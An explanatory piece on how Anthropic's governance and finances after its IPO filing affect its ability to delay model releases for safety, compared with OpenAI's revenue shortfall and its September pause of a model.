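Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who could make the company miss a revenue target for the sake of safety. Before each release, an internal team checks whether the model could help cyberattackers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the company's plans are safe enough. If their case rests heavily on other developers creating similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the right to elect most of the board.

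The founders still have the strongest position. According to Mowshowitz, their special class of shares will let them largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and together with employees they can overrule the trust. This protects them from impatient shareholders, so they can accept a bad quarter, but it doesn't commit them to doing so. To sue to enforce the terms of the trust, an outside shareholder would need to hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year beforehand and throughout the case. A tenth of the whole company was worth about $166 billion in early December.

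Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including continuing computing bills and the effect on managers' pay. This would be a useful commitment if the board set the money aside, because the safety team would not have to ask for a delay when the company could least afford one. Anthropic could easily pay for such a delay now. Losing a third of a quarter's revenue would cost it about $5.7 billion, less than 3 percent of the money it had on hand and raised in November. The same delay would be much harder to accept if sales were falling and the computing bills were due.

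### No AI downturn so far

That combination hasn't occurred yet, so no AI downturn has tested whether developers would protect their safety spending. Share prices fell in the autumn sell-off, but company earnings did not. The Korea Times reports that profit forecasts had risen over three months for 60 of 86 large Nasdaq companies, yet shares in 37 of those 60 had fallen. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, which would still be unusually high in almost any other industry.

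OpenAI is closer to a real test of what a downturn does to safety spending. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in September, so either at least one estimate is wrong or the two measure different things. OpenAI has also cut the size of its latest funding round and committed to buying about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

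People familiar with OpenAI's finances blamed the slowdown largely on a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Halting GPT-6.1 Astra as a precaution in September may also have contributed, since it left the company without a release planned for October. OpenAI still had more than $130 billion at the end of the third quarter, so it doesn't yet have to cut safety work to pay its bills. But the next time its researchers ask to hold back a model, its managers will be under much more financial pressure than they were in September.
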